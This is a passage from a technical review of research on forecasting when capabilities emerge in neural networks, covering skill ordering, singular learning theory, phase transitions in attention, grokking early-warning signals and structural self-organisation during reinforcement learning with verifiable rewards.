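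The other reservation is that the tasks a model never learned all tie for last place. If two models failed the same 30 tasks out of 90 and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.69. Some of the measured agreement could therefore show only that the models failed to learn the same tasks. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because lowering the pass mark to 50 per cent, which should leave fewer tasks in last place, raised the average correlation to 0.86 across 36 pairs.

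In 54 of 76 cases (71 per cent), the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. If the order were random, the composite would come last only a third of the time, so 71 per cent is well above chance. But the checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, and a composite that emerged in the same interval as its components is included in the 54.

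All three complete reversals involved giving a first letter. The dependencies also reflect how the task designer breaks down a task, and a model may learn it differently. A person would translate "bonjour" and then take the first letter of "hello", but a model could learn that the answer begins with "h" without being able to produce the whole word. Liu and colleagues likewise say that their task structure is not a claim about the model's internal workings.

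### Predicting the learning curve of an unseen task

Liu and colleagues predicted how scores on composite tasks change during training, not just the order in which skills appear. For each task, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it answered and averaged this over prompts it got right. The resulting list of numbers is called the task's function vector. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its score at every checkpoint from the scores of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors.

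Across models, the average $R^2$ between the predicted and real curves ranged from 0.68 to 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, $R^2$ was 0.99 for translating French words into English capitals, with an average error of under two percentage points, but only 0.51 for translating English words into French capitals.

An $R^2$ of this kind measures whether two curves rise and fall together, regardless of their heights, so a prediction that was always half the true score would get a perfect 1. When Liu and colleagues predicted scores from simple tasks alone, $R^2$ fell modestly for most models and rose for two, but the average error increased by 13.5 percentage points. Composite tasks therefore have something in common that isn't apparent from their components, possibly the difficulty of chaining any steps together.

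The method is also limited to estimating a task's score at a given checkpoint from other tasks' scores at the same checkpoint, so it doesn't forecast later scores. It needs function vectors, which come from correct answers, so some version of the model must already be able to do the task. The method could save developers a lot of testing on finished or half-finished runs, but it would not have predicted an ability that no checkpoint yet had.

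### From order to dates, and from word tasks to reasoning

A stable order of skills is useful even if it doesn't predict when each one will appear. Liu and colleagues suggest using their tasks to check whether a model in training is ahead of schedule or behind. If a dangerous capability were known to need certain simpler skills, developers could also start testing for it more often once those skills appeared. But the models learned the same tasks at different times, and developers can't tell from the order whether the next skill is a billion tokens away or a trillion. To predict that, they also need a way to estimate timing, such as Aoyama and colleagues' fitted formula or a threshold like the one from percolation.

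Predicting the order of two skills is also much easier when they differ greatly in difficulty, as copying a string and three-step arithmetic do. The suite of Liu and colleagues covers a very wide range of difficulty, which helps to produce high correlations. Developers more often want to know the order of skills that are similar in difficulty, for instance whether a model will learn to find software flaws before it learns to exploit them.

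The order of skills is even harder to predict for open-ended reasoning, because nobody has a list of the component skills. In a task like "RUNNING", the designer has fixed the two operations and their sequence, and only one answer is right. A model working on a proof has to choose the operations itself, and it may compensate for a missing skill by using a different method. Liu and colleagues mention a related problem with GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems: when a model stops improving, its score does not show whether it is limited by arithmetic, planning or understanding the question. Reinforcement learning makes prediction more difficult because the model then trains on text it wrote, so the frequencies in the original data no longer determine what it practises.

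## Whether statistical physics predicts when a circuit forms

We can know the sequence in which a model learns skills without knowing when it will learn each one. In statistical physics, the theory of a magnet or a laser gives something like a date, which is the temperature or pump strength at which order appears. Several research groups have tried to calculate similar thresholds for neural networks. Most start from the free energy, which in physics determines which of several states a system will favour.

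### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, which applies this idea to Bayesian inference. A Bayesian learner never settles on one set of parameters. It gives every possible set $w$ a weight proportional to $\varphi(w)\,e^{-nL(w)}$, where $\varphi(w)$ is a starting preference, $n$ is the number of examples and $L(w)$ is the average loss on them. The free energy of a region of similar parameters is minus the logarithm of the region's total weight:

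$$F = -\log \int_{\text{region}} e^{-nL(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw$$

The region with the lowest free energy therefore dominates. A region can have a large total weight because its best loss, $L$, is low, or because a large volume of parameters comes close to that loss. After $n$ examples, "close" means within about $1/n$, since the weight of anything worse falls off exponentially. The volume of parameters within $\varepsilon$ of the best loss shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. At $\varepsilon = 1/n$ this is $n^{-\lambda}$, so the total weight is about $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$, and

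$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. If the loss depends on one parameter as $w^2$, the values within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum form an interval of width $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. For $w^4$ the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A parameter with no effect on the loss adds nothing to $\lambda$. Steepness does not change $\lambda$ either, so $100w^2$ also gives 1/2. An ordinary statistical model with $d$ independent parameters has $\lambda = d/2$, so $2\lambda$ works as an effective number of parameters. Redundancy makes this number smaller in neural networks. The earlier example of a capability with strength $ab$ has two parameters, but its best solutions form the curve $ab = 1$. Moving along the curve does not change the loss, so $\lambda$ is 1/2 instead of 1.

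The formula sets accuracy against complexity. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one and a $\lambda$ that is 100 higher. It has the lower free energy once

$$0.01\,n > 100 \ln n,$$

which happens when $n$ exceeds roughly 117,000. At 50,000 examples, the better fit is worth 500 nats and the extra complexity costs 1,082, so the simple solution dominates. At 200,000 examples, the better fit is worth 2,000 nats and the complexity costs 1,221. The switch is very sharp. With just 1 per cent more examples than the crossover requires, the complex solution already has about 40,000 times the weight of the simple one. This is a first-order transition, since the favoured solution changes all at once.

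The calculation needs the loss and the $\lambda$ of both solutions, however, and for a circuit in a language model nobody can measure either before the circuit exists. The date is also fairly sensitive to them. If the loss advantage were 0.009 nats instead of 0.01, the crossover would move to about 131,000 examples. (Patterning, which Hoogland favours, runs the same mathematics in reverse.)

### How researchers estimate λ

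For a transformer, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by shaking the network slightly and seeing how much worse it gets. They start from a checkpoint $w^*$ and take many small steps, each combining a gradient step with random noise, while a weak pull keeps the parameters near $w^*$. Then they average the loss along this walk and calculate

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big[\,\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\,\big],$$

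where a larger $n\beta$ means less noise. This works for the same reason that every spring in a warm object holds the same average energy, however stiff it is. A direction in which the loss rises as $w^2$ adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{n\beta}$ to the average loss, whatever its steepness, and a direction in which it rises as $w^4$ adds half as much. The total rise is $\lambda/(n\beta)$.

Estimates of $\lambda$ came out a little low in one test where theory gives the true value. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and $r$ hidden units, for which $\lambda = 100r - 0.5r^2$. The curve fitted to the estimates had the right shape, but its coefficients, 87.3 and 0.429, were 13 to 14 per cent too small.

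Estimates from the middle of training are harder to interpret, because $\lambda$ is defined only at a minimum of the loss and a network in training is usually not at one. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, got stable values throughout training once the pull towards $w^*$ was strong enough. Estimating $\lambda$ at all the checkpoints of a model with only 3 million parameters took them about 200 hours on one high-end graphics processor, though a faster version for repeat runs took about two hours per run.

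### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which does not weigh all possible parameters as Bayesian inference does. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) points out that genuine Bayesian inference takes too much computation for practical networks, so developers use local search on a fixed sample. It adds that networks built from functions with kinks would need a separate theory.

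Free energy determines which state is favoured, but how long the change takes depends on the barrier between the states. At room temperature and pressure, graphite has a lower free energy than diamond, yet diamonds don't turn into graphite on any human timescale because the atoms would first have to pass through arrangements of much higher energy. Predicting the training step at which a circuit forms likewise requires knowing the barrier as well as the free energies.

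The $n$ in the formula is also the number of distinct examples, not the number of steps. The two are easy to confuse because they grow together when a run reads each text once. But when a run repeats the same small dataset, $n$ stays fixed, so the formula predicts no crossover however long the run lasts.

Some evidence connects the theory to gradient training. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) studied tiny networks that pass through several arrangements during gradient training. The known transitions all lowered the loss and raised $\lambda$, as they would if each matched a Bayesian crossover at some positive $n$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model late training as diffusion through a porous material. They find that, with reasonable settings, gradient descent ends up with weights distributed much like a Bayesian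 learner's, except that some regions are hard to reach. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) proposes a different free energy, the expected loss minus a temperature times the spread of the weights, with the learning rate setting the temperature. These results mostly concern where training ends up, but when a capability emerges depends on how training gets there. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the link between the theory and stages in ordinary training as a conjecture.

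### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues tested the connection by tracking $\hat\lambda$ while they trained a transformer with two layers of attention heads on ordinary text. They divided the run into five stages using plateaus, where the estimate briefly stopped rising or falling. They checked what the model had learned in each stage only after they had set these divisions.

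| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts which token tends to follow the current one |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses the position of tokens |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the preceding token form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the model benefits from context |
| 5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

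A single number, calculated without any knowledge of circuits, separated the two halves of the induction circuit, which is impressive. Repeat runs with other seeds gave similar divisions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) uses the same five stages but still lists the main change in the fifth stage as undetermined.

However, $\lambda$ marked the stages only as they happened. Hoogland and colleagues claim only that the stages coincide with changes in structure and behaviour. They found the plateaus by smoothing the finished curve, and someone watching a run could not tell a plateau from a pause until the estimate started moving again.

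The same run did contain an earlier sign. During the second stage, before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, the heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to write to and read from the same directions in the network's internal vectors. The researchers had to compare the heads' weights to see this, because $\lambda$ did not reveal it. They knew which heads to compare because they had seen the finished circuit.

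The theory also does not fully explain the curve. In the standard crossover, the network moves to a solution with lower loss and higher $\lambda$, but in the third stage $\hat\lambda$ fell. A lower $\lambda$ at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full account of such stages as an open problem.

A second, smaller transformer, which learned to fit a linear rule to examples in its context, showed a possible practical use of $\lambda$. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and $\hat\lambda$ dropped sharply. A developer watching the loss would have missed the worsening on large inputs. The drop in $\hat\lambda$ would have prompted a closer look, although it would not have identified the problem. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local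 Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduces refined versions of the measure, which give more detail than one number for the whole network.

### A copy head with and without warning

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studies the copy head, a circuit small enough for a full calculation. The copy head is the first half of the induction circuit and records the preceding token at each position. The network in the paper has one layer of attention, reads sequences of random tokens and must output the preceding token at every position.

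They averaged over all the weights that produce the same attention pattern, which leaves a function of the pattern alone that plays the part of a free energy. Then they wrote the pattern $G$ as a mixture:

$$G = c_1\,\frac{\mathbf{1}}{L} + c_G\,\frac{G^*}{\sqrt{L}}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the sequence, $\mathbf{1}$ is a table filled with ones, which spreads attention evenly, and $G^*$ is the table that attends only to the preceding token. The order parameters are $c_1$ and $c_G$. The control parameter is the number of training sequences, $P$, because increasing it strengthens the data's push towards structured attention, which a preference for small weights opposes.

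How the circuit forms depends on whether the network uses linear or softmax attention. Linear attention uses the matches between queries and keys directly as weights. Past a threshold in $P$, $c_1$ grows continuously from zero and the network attends to everything evenly, which is a second-order transition. With a few hundred sequences, attention then shifts smoothly to the preceding token. With ordinary softmax attention, the weights always sum to one, so the network attends evenly by default. At about 300 sequences, its favoured pattern jumps straight to copying, which is a first-order transition.

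Two simplified free energies show why this matters for warning signs. For a second-order transition, take

$$s(m) = \frac{r}{2}m^2 + \frac{1}{4}m^4,$$

where $m$ is the order parameter and $r$ falls as the data increase. While $r$ is positive, the minimum is at $m = 0$, and random fluctuations around it have a variance of about $1/(\Lambda r)$, where $\Lambda$ measures the size of the system. As $r$ drops from 0.1 to 0.01, the variance grows tenfold. These are the critical fluctuations that Haken described as precursors.

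For a first-order transition, take

$$s(m) = \frac{r}{2}m^2 - \frac{1}{4}m^4 + \frac{1}{6}m^6.$$

A second minimum appears when $r$ falls below 0.25. At $r = 0.1875$ it is exactly as deep as the first, and the favoured value of $m$ jumps from 0 to about 0.87. As $r$ falls between these values, the variance around $m = 0$ rises only from $4/\Lambda$ to $5.3/\Lambda$, so a researcher monitoring fluctuations would see almost no warning of the jump.

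Lavie and colleagues derive a formula for the number of sequences at which copying with softmax attention begins, and it matched trained networks over a range of sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes. To leading order, the threshold grows as $L \ln^2 L$, where $L$ is the sequence length, so going from 25 tokens to 50 should nearly triple the data required. Their conclusion that the onset is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities" is therefore too strong as a statement about forecasting, because the onset may be predictable from the data and the architecture even when measurements of the network's current state give no warning.

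The absence of a precursor may not carry over to real training runs either. Each point on their curves is a separate network trained on a different amount of data, so the jump is between networks, not between training steps. A network trained by gradient descent can also stay in the old state after another state becomes favoured. In the simplified example, the old state remains stable until $r$ reaches zero, and a network that stayed in it until then would show growing fluctuations before the jump.

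The theory fits softmax attention better than linear attention. For linear attention, its formula predicts the first transition at about 23 sequences, but in experiments it occurred at around 100. The reported results for linear attention also come only from runs that reached the best minimum, whereas all softmax runs reached it.

Even if a copy head forms without warning, it can still be an early sign of the copying ability that follows, as it was in the runs that Howe forecast. Public Pythia checkpoints show the same order of events. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the score of the preceding-token heads was already 0.37, roughly ten times its starting level, while repeating a sequence improved the models' predictions by only 0.022 nats. One stage later, the improvement was 9.7 nats. A lack of fluctuations therefore shouldn't reassure developers, and a list of the parts that a dangerous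 capability needs may be more useful to them than any general measure of instability.

### Grokking as a test case

Hidden progress is easiest to study in grokking, where a network memorises its training examples and generalises only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported the effect in 2022. The standard task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With a modulus of 97, 60 + 50 is 13. Xu (2026) recounts in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* that small transformers can memorise such sums in hundreds of steps but need thousands to generalise. For most of that time, neither the training loss nor the test score shows that generalisation is approaching.

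In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what one of these networks had learned. It represented numbers as angles on a circle and added them using trigonometric identities. They divided training into memorisation, formation of the circuit and a final clean-up in which the memorised answers faded. The circuit grew while the test score was still flat, so a measure of its growth showed progress that the score did not. But they could define that measure only because they had already analysed the finished network. Much of the research since then has been aimed at finding measures that do not require this analysis.

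Singular learning theory offers one explanation of grokking. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) treats memorising and generalising as two solutions with almost no training loss, so the one with the lower learning coefficient, $\lambda$, is favoured. Across 100 runs, the estimate $\hat\lambda$, calculated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen sums improved.

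The evidence that the generalising solution is simpler comes from Cullen and colleagues' measured curve rather than their formulas. For numbers up to 52 and 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give a $\lambda$ of at most 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, although the simpler solution should have the lower $\lambda$. The two values are not really comparable, because the first is calculated as if half of the network were frozen, and Cullen and colleagues describe the second as a reference value that real solutions may fall below.

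The theory also cannot predict when the change will happen, as Cullen and colleagues make clear. Suppose a network trains on 1,124 sums and $\lambda$ is 100 lower for the generalising solution than for the memorising one. The generalising solution's free energy is then about 700 nats lower from the first step, so a Bayesian learner would choose it immediately. The network still memorises first, and the delay comes entirely from the dynamics of gradient descent.

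Lakkapragada tested whether the size of the free-energy change nevertheless predicts the delay, by analogy with the law that relates the speed of a chemical reaction to temperature and an energy barrier. Of 500 small networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada judged the trend consistent with the hypothesis, but the free-energy change explained little of the variation in delay. A repeat on another kind of toy network was inconclusive, and the direction of the trend depended on how he detected transitions. The weak result is unsurprising, because the speed of a chemical reaction depends on the height of the barrier, not on the difference in free energy between the start and the end. Lakkapragada proposes measuring the barrier next. Even a strong correlation would not have allowed a forecast, because the free-energy change is known only after a network has grokked.

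### Early-warning measures for grokking

Other researchers look for a warning without a theory of which solution is favoured. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly a network's internal vectors spread over the available directions:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $d$ is the number of directions and $p_k$ is the share of the variation along the $k$-th. The measure is 1 if the vectors vary equally in all directions and 0 if they vary in only one. In all ten runs, it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. Intervening to keep the vectors spread out delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, so the measure probably reflects part of the cause.

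Entropy collapse is less convincing as a forecasting tool. A result of ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate of 69 per cent, and another task had a threshold of 0.655. The entropy also collapsed in simpler networks without attention, although they never grokked. A formula for the remaining time gave forecasts 12,370 steps ahead on average, but the margin was 6,000 steps either way, so the interval was nearly as long as the lead time. The statistics also need checking, because Truong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.248 with a confidence interval from −0.049 to 0.050, which does not contain that value.

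Xu's measure compares the results of updating a network on two batches in opposite orders, starting from the same weights. The further apart the two results are, relative to the size of the gradients, the more strongly the loss surface curves. This difference rose before generalisation in all 15 grokking runs on a task about nested brackets, and in 11 of 12 runs on a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into actions.

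For the command task, Xu fitted the lead as $0.149\,t^{1.18}$, where $t$ is the step at which the network groks. At $t = 1{,}700$ this gives about 970 steps of warning. The formula cannot hold for slow runs, because beyond roughly 39,000 steps it gives a lead longer than the run, and the slowest run took about 115,000. Long leads are also not always useful. Xu reports that in slow runs the warning came with 90 to 97 per cent of the time to grokking still ahead, so a warning at step 3,000 would mean grokking anywhere between steps 30,000 and 100,000.

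The size of the weights is a more familiar signal, but it usually shifts at or after the transition, according to *ILDR* (2026), which proposes another detector.

Howe's study of induction circuits grew out of a stricter test of such measures on 466 grokking runs, some of which never generalised. In a familiar training setup, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60 per cent of the delay, and raised no false alarms on networks that had learned the wrong structure. It failed when Howe changed the training recipe to separate the size of the weights from generalisation, because this disrupted the signals that had prevented false alarms. On a set of arithmetic runs that included networks blocked from generalising, no forecaster kept false alarms below 5 per cent. One measure that needed no labelled data at first gave 34,200 steps of warning, but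 it raised false alarms in fresh runs and turned out to be detecting mostly Howe's own interventions. Rising before every success is therefore not enough to make a measure a forecast, since it may also rise before failures.

### Five geometric measures compared

In *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, Billa (2026) compared several kinds of measure on the same models. Billa trained transformers of five sizes, from 405,000 to 85 million parameters, on eight tasks ranging from copying tokens to multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. This gave 120 combinations of task, level and model. A capability counted as having emerged once accuracy stayed above 10 per cent for five checkpoints in a row. Because levels of the same task are closely related, Billa puts the number of effectively independent cases at about 40.

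One of the five measures, RankMe, is closely related to Truong and colleagues' entropy. It estimates how many directions a model's internal vectors use on a given task. Billa counted a measure as leading if its changes matched later changes in performance better than they matched simultaneous changes.

| Measure | What it captures | Share of cases in which it led |
|---|---|---|
| RankMe | Directions in use in the internal vectors | 86% |
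| Fisher effective rank | Variety of gradients across examples of a task | about 62% |
| Gradient covariance rank | Variety of gradients across training batches | about 50% |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalues | Steepest curvature of the loss | 17% |
| $\hat\lambda$ | Complexity of the current solution | 0 of 24 |

The RankMe figure is for the smallest model, where the median lead was about 700 steps, which is short compared with the 44,500 steps this model needed to learn two-digit by one-digit multiplication. In larger models, the share of cases in which RankMe led fell to 25 per cent, mainly because easy tasks emerged during the first few hundred steps, when everything inside the network was changing at once. On the four hard tasks, RankMe still led in at least 75 per cent of cases at the sizes tested.

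$\hat\lambda$ changed at the same time as performance in 23 of its 24 cases, and afterwards in the other. Hoogland and colleagues also report that transitions in $\lambda$ coincided with changes in behaviour, although Billa describes their transitions as coming first. RankMe was also the fastest of the five measures to calculate, taking about one second per checkpoint for the smallest model, compared with 11 seconds for $\hat\lambda$.

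RankMe changed before tasks emerged, but that was not enough to predict emergence. Its early values correlated with the order in which tasks emerged, at between 0.57 and 0.90 depending on model size, but mostly because they separated easy tasks from hard ones, a distinction already clear from the task descriptions. For pairs of easy tasks, they gave the right order only 27 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. For pairs of hard tasks, they were right 78 per cent of the time, partly because sorting was clearly the easiest and multiplication the hardest. When a pair of tasks emerged in one order in a small model and the opposite order in a larger one, RankMe predicted the direction of the swap in 26 per cent of cases.

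Every task emerged in every model, so Billa could not test for false alarms. The comparison also used complete records of each run, but a developer in the middle of training has only the record up to that point.

The warnings mostly disappeared in language models trained on ordinary text. Billa tested three Pythia models with small sets of questions on skills including grammar, analogies, arithmetic, factual recall and reasoning. The early collapse in RankMe appeared again, and the question sets ranked in the same order in the two smaller models. But RankMe changed after performance did in the 160-million-parameter model, and the results were inconsistent in the 410-million-parameter model. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, RankMe showed no distinctive change around step 65,000, when the model's arithmetic performance was known to change abruptly.

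Billa's explanation is that the small transformers trained on exactly the tasks being measured, whereas Pythia learned many overlapping skills from mixed text, with arithmetic not separated from the rest. The question sets were also small, some with as few as 16 examples, so noise may have hidden a real signal. Larger sets could show whether it did. If Billa's explanation is right, though, larger sets will not help much, and a developer would first have to find out which parts of the training text exercise the capability.

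## Whether reasoning organises itself during reinforcement learning

During pretraining, a developer can at least search the text for passages that exercise a capability. This is harder during reinforcement learning, because the model learns mostly from answers it wrote itself. In *How LLMs Learn to Reason*, Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of self-organisation to this stage. They aim to turn reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) from black-box optimisation into "a predictable process of structural self-organization". In the training method they study, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and the update makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

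### The concept network

The theory groups histories into states. A history is a problem plus everything the model has written so far, and two histories belong to the same state if the model gives the same probabilities to every possible continuation. For example, a model that has found $x = 7$ by substitution may continue exactly as if it had found it by elimination. The theory then treats reasoning as a random walk among states, from a question to an answer.

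Nobody can yet map all these states in a large language model, so Hu and colleagues simulate a bare network of 800 nodes, each with 40 exits. From node $i$, the walker moves to node $j$ with a probability $\pi(j \mid i)$ proportional to the strength $\theta_{ij}$ of that link. There are 128 problems, each consisting of a question node and an answer node. The walker makes 128 attempts at each problem, with at most 20 steps per attempt, and the strengths then change by

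$$\Delta\theta_{ij} \propto \sum_m A_m \nabla_{\theta_{ij}} \log \pi(j \mid i),$$

where $A_m$ is the reward for attempt $m$ minus the average reward for that problem. Links on successful paths get stronger and the rest get weaker.

Problems interact when their paths cross. Suppose the paths for problems A and B pass through the same node. Exit 1 leads to A's answer with probability $a$, exit 2 leads to B's answer with probability $b$, and the wrong exit always fails. If the walker takes exit 1 with probability $x$, the average success is

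$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,a x + b(1 - x)\,], \qquad \frac{dJ}{dx} = \frac{a - b}{2}.$$

With $a = 0.9$, $b = 0.6$ and $x = 0.5$, the walker solves A 45 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. Since $a$ is larger than $b$, training pushes $x$ towards 1, where the walker solves A 90 per cent of the time but can no longer solve B. The average success rate still rises, from 37.5 to 45 per cent. If a third problem also needed exit 2, and the walker solved it from there 60 per cent of the time, training would favour exit 2 instead. Paths therefore merge if they are compatible and compete if they are not. Hu and colleagues call this competition frustration, a term physicists use for demands that no single arrangement can satisfy.

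The walker has to choose between A and B because it keeps no record of which problem it is solving. A transformer has the question in its input at every step, so it can take exit 1 for A and exit 2 for B. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, these would be two different states, so they would not conflict. Competition in a language model would have to come from the weights that the two problems share, which the walker's network does not represent.

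### The frozen tree

In the simulation, many short, separate paths, which Hu and colleagues call skill islands, appeared by about step 20. By step 50 a dominant cluster was forming, and by step 800 the strong links had joined into one sparse tree, with many questions feeding into shared routes. The average number of links per node stayed close to two throughout, and Hu and colleagues treat this as the main evidence for their theory.

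However, their way of counting links guarantees this number. They count a link only if the walker takes it with a probability above 0.95. A node's exit probabilities add up to one, so each node has at most one such link leading out. A connected cluster of $n$ nodes therefore has at most $n$ links, and it needs at least $n - 1$ to stay connected. Each link has two ends, so the average number of links per node lies between $2 - 2/n$ and 2, or between 1.98 and 2 for a cluster of 100 nodes. The tree-like shape follows from the same rule. The simulation does show the islands joining up, which the rule does not guarantee, but we should expect some joining anyway. If every node chose one exit at random from the whole network, the largest cluster would contain about three quarters of the nodes on average.

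### From the network to a language model

Hu and colleagues compare the bare network with two transformers. The smaller one has 14,000 parameters and learned a sliding puzzle with 120 positions and three possible moves, starting from random weights. Because the puzzle is so small, they could check exactly which histories had the same future. They measured merging by the compression

$$R_c = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct futures}}{\text{number of decision points}}.$$

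Late in training, it was between 65 and 91 per cent according to the main text, and between 78 and 93 per cent according to the appendix, from runs with a single random seed.

High compression is weak evidence that the model shares reasoning between problems. A model that has learned one four-move shortest route for each of the 700 problems has 2,800 decision points. The future at each point is a list of one to four remaining moves, and three possible moves allow only $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120$ such lists, so compression is at least 96 per cent. For six-move problems, the same calculation gives at least 74 per cent. By the strictest measure, the trained models finished at about 93 and 84 per cent respectively.

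Hu and colleagues also argue that merging is unavoidable, because the number of futures a model can distinguish grows at most exponentially with its number of parameters, $d$. But a limit of around $e^{14{,}000}$ would not force any merging, since that number has about 6,000 digits and the puzzle allows only roughly half a million sequences of 12 moves per problem.

The larger transformer has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning began, it had already learned to reason by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and could solve 44 per cent of a sample of training problems at the first attempt. Any order that formed during this run therefore did not create the model's ability to reason.

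### Answer length, forgetting and loss of variety

The theory's first prediction is that correct answers get shorter and then longer, as they did in all three systems. According to Hu and colleagues, the model first finds short solutions to separate problems. It later attaches new problems to the existing tree, and the paths get longer because a tree has no shortcuts.

A simpler possible explanation for the rise is that the model starts solving harder problems, which take more steps. If easy problems take four steps and hard ones take ten, a model that solves only the easy ones has an average correct length of four. Once it solves equally many of both, the average is seven, although no solution has become longer. Hu and colleagues rule out a switch to harder problems because their set of problems is fixed, but the set of solved problems still changes. When they trained on a single problem,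 correct answers only got shorter, which fits both explanations. Comparing lengths only on problems that the model solves both early and late in training would help distinguish them.

The second prediction is that a trained model is fragile. If a few links connect large parts of the tree, a brief round of supervised training, in which the model imitates given solutions, can break them and make many problems unsolvable at once. The skills beyond the broken links survive, so accuracy should recover quickly. Both the bare network and the large transformer lost accuracy abruptly and recovered quickly when reinforcement learning resumed. The quick recovery suggests that the models still had the ability, but it does not show that a few links had broken, because a temporary change in how the model writes its answers could produce the same drop and recovery.

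The third prediction is that the model finds the widest range of solutions around the time of greatest competition and loses variety afterwards. The loss occurred on one of two tests. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the share that the large transformer solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 66.6 to 69.8 per cent by step 200, then fell to 64.4 per cent by step 1,800. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 55.9 to 66.2 per cent over the whole run.

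### Annealed-RLVR

Annealed-RLVR, the training method that Hu and colleagues derive from their theory, interrupts reinforcement learning with a brief round of supervised training. This is modelled on annealing a metal, which is heated so that its atoms can rearrange, then cooled slowly. The supervised training corresponds to the heating, and the reinforcement learning that follows corresponds to the cooling. The supervised training should come when competition is greatest, before the islands have joined into a fragile tree.

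For the large transformer, this was around step 100. Hu and colleagues had the model attempt each training problem up to 60 times and collected 3,933 correct solutions to problems that it solved less than 10 per cent of the time. They trained the model on these solutions for two passes and then resumed reinforcement learning. The table compares the result with ordinary RLVR at step 1,800.

| Problems | Attempts | Before training (%) | Standard RLVR (%) | Annealed-RLVR (%) |
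|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training sample | 1 | 43.7 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Training sample | 128 | 82.2 | 88.0 | 91.2 |
| Minerva | 1 | 23.9 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Minerva | 128 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| AIME | 1 | 20.1 | 28.1 | 27.9 |
| AIME | 64 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 67.7 |

The method made little difference to how often the model succeeded on its first attempt, but it let the model solve a wider range of problems when given many attempts. The published error estimates cover variation between sampled answers, not between training runs, so we do not know how often the gain would recur if training were repeated. The annealed model also received extra practice on its hardest problems, which might have helped at another point in training too.

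To control for timing, Hu and colleagues ran a round of supervised training at step 400, and accuracy collapsed. They say it used the same data, but their appendix describes 798 solutions, chosen in a different way, instead of 3,933, and a learning rate two thirds higher. The interventions in the bare network also differed in strength. The gentle one raised the probability of each weak link on a chosen path to 0.1, and the harmful one to 0.5. The harm could therefore have come from the later timing, the different data or the stronger intervention.

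The theory does not predict when competition will peak either, so a developer has to watch the reward curve and judge when it has bent from fast to slow learning. Hu and colleagues describe step 50 in the bare network as "empirically determined", and they place step 100 in the language model near that bend. The bare network does suggest that a two-stage curve should appear if there are many problems but far fewer than there are nodes. To predict the step at which competition peaks, the theory would have to derive it from quantities such as the number of problems, how often their solutions overlap, and the learning rate.

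### Learning at criticality

Some of the same researchers had already trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single problem, an addition of seven-digit numbers in base 7 (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond*). The model's success on that sum rose abruptly. During the rise, its accuracy on 128 other sums peaked at about 7 per cent, or roughly nine sums, and then declined while the model continued to solve the original sum perfectly.

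Cai and colleagues explain the peak using a minimal network of 8,000 nodes and a single problem. Near the transition, the walker's path lengths varied most, and the lengths of long paths followed a power law, $P(L) \sim L^{-0.16}$. They interpret both results as signs of a second-order phase transition, at which the model explores most widely.

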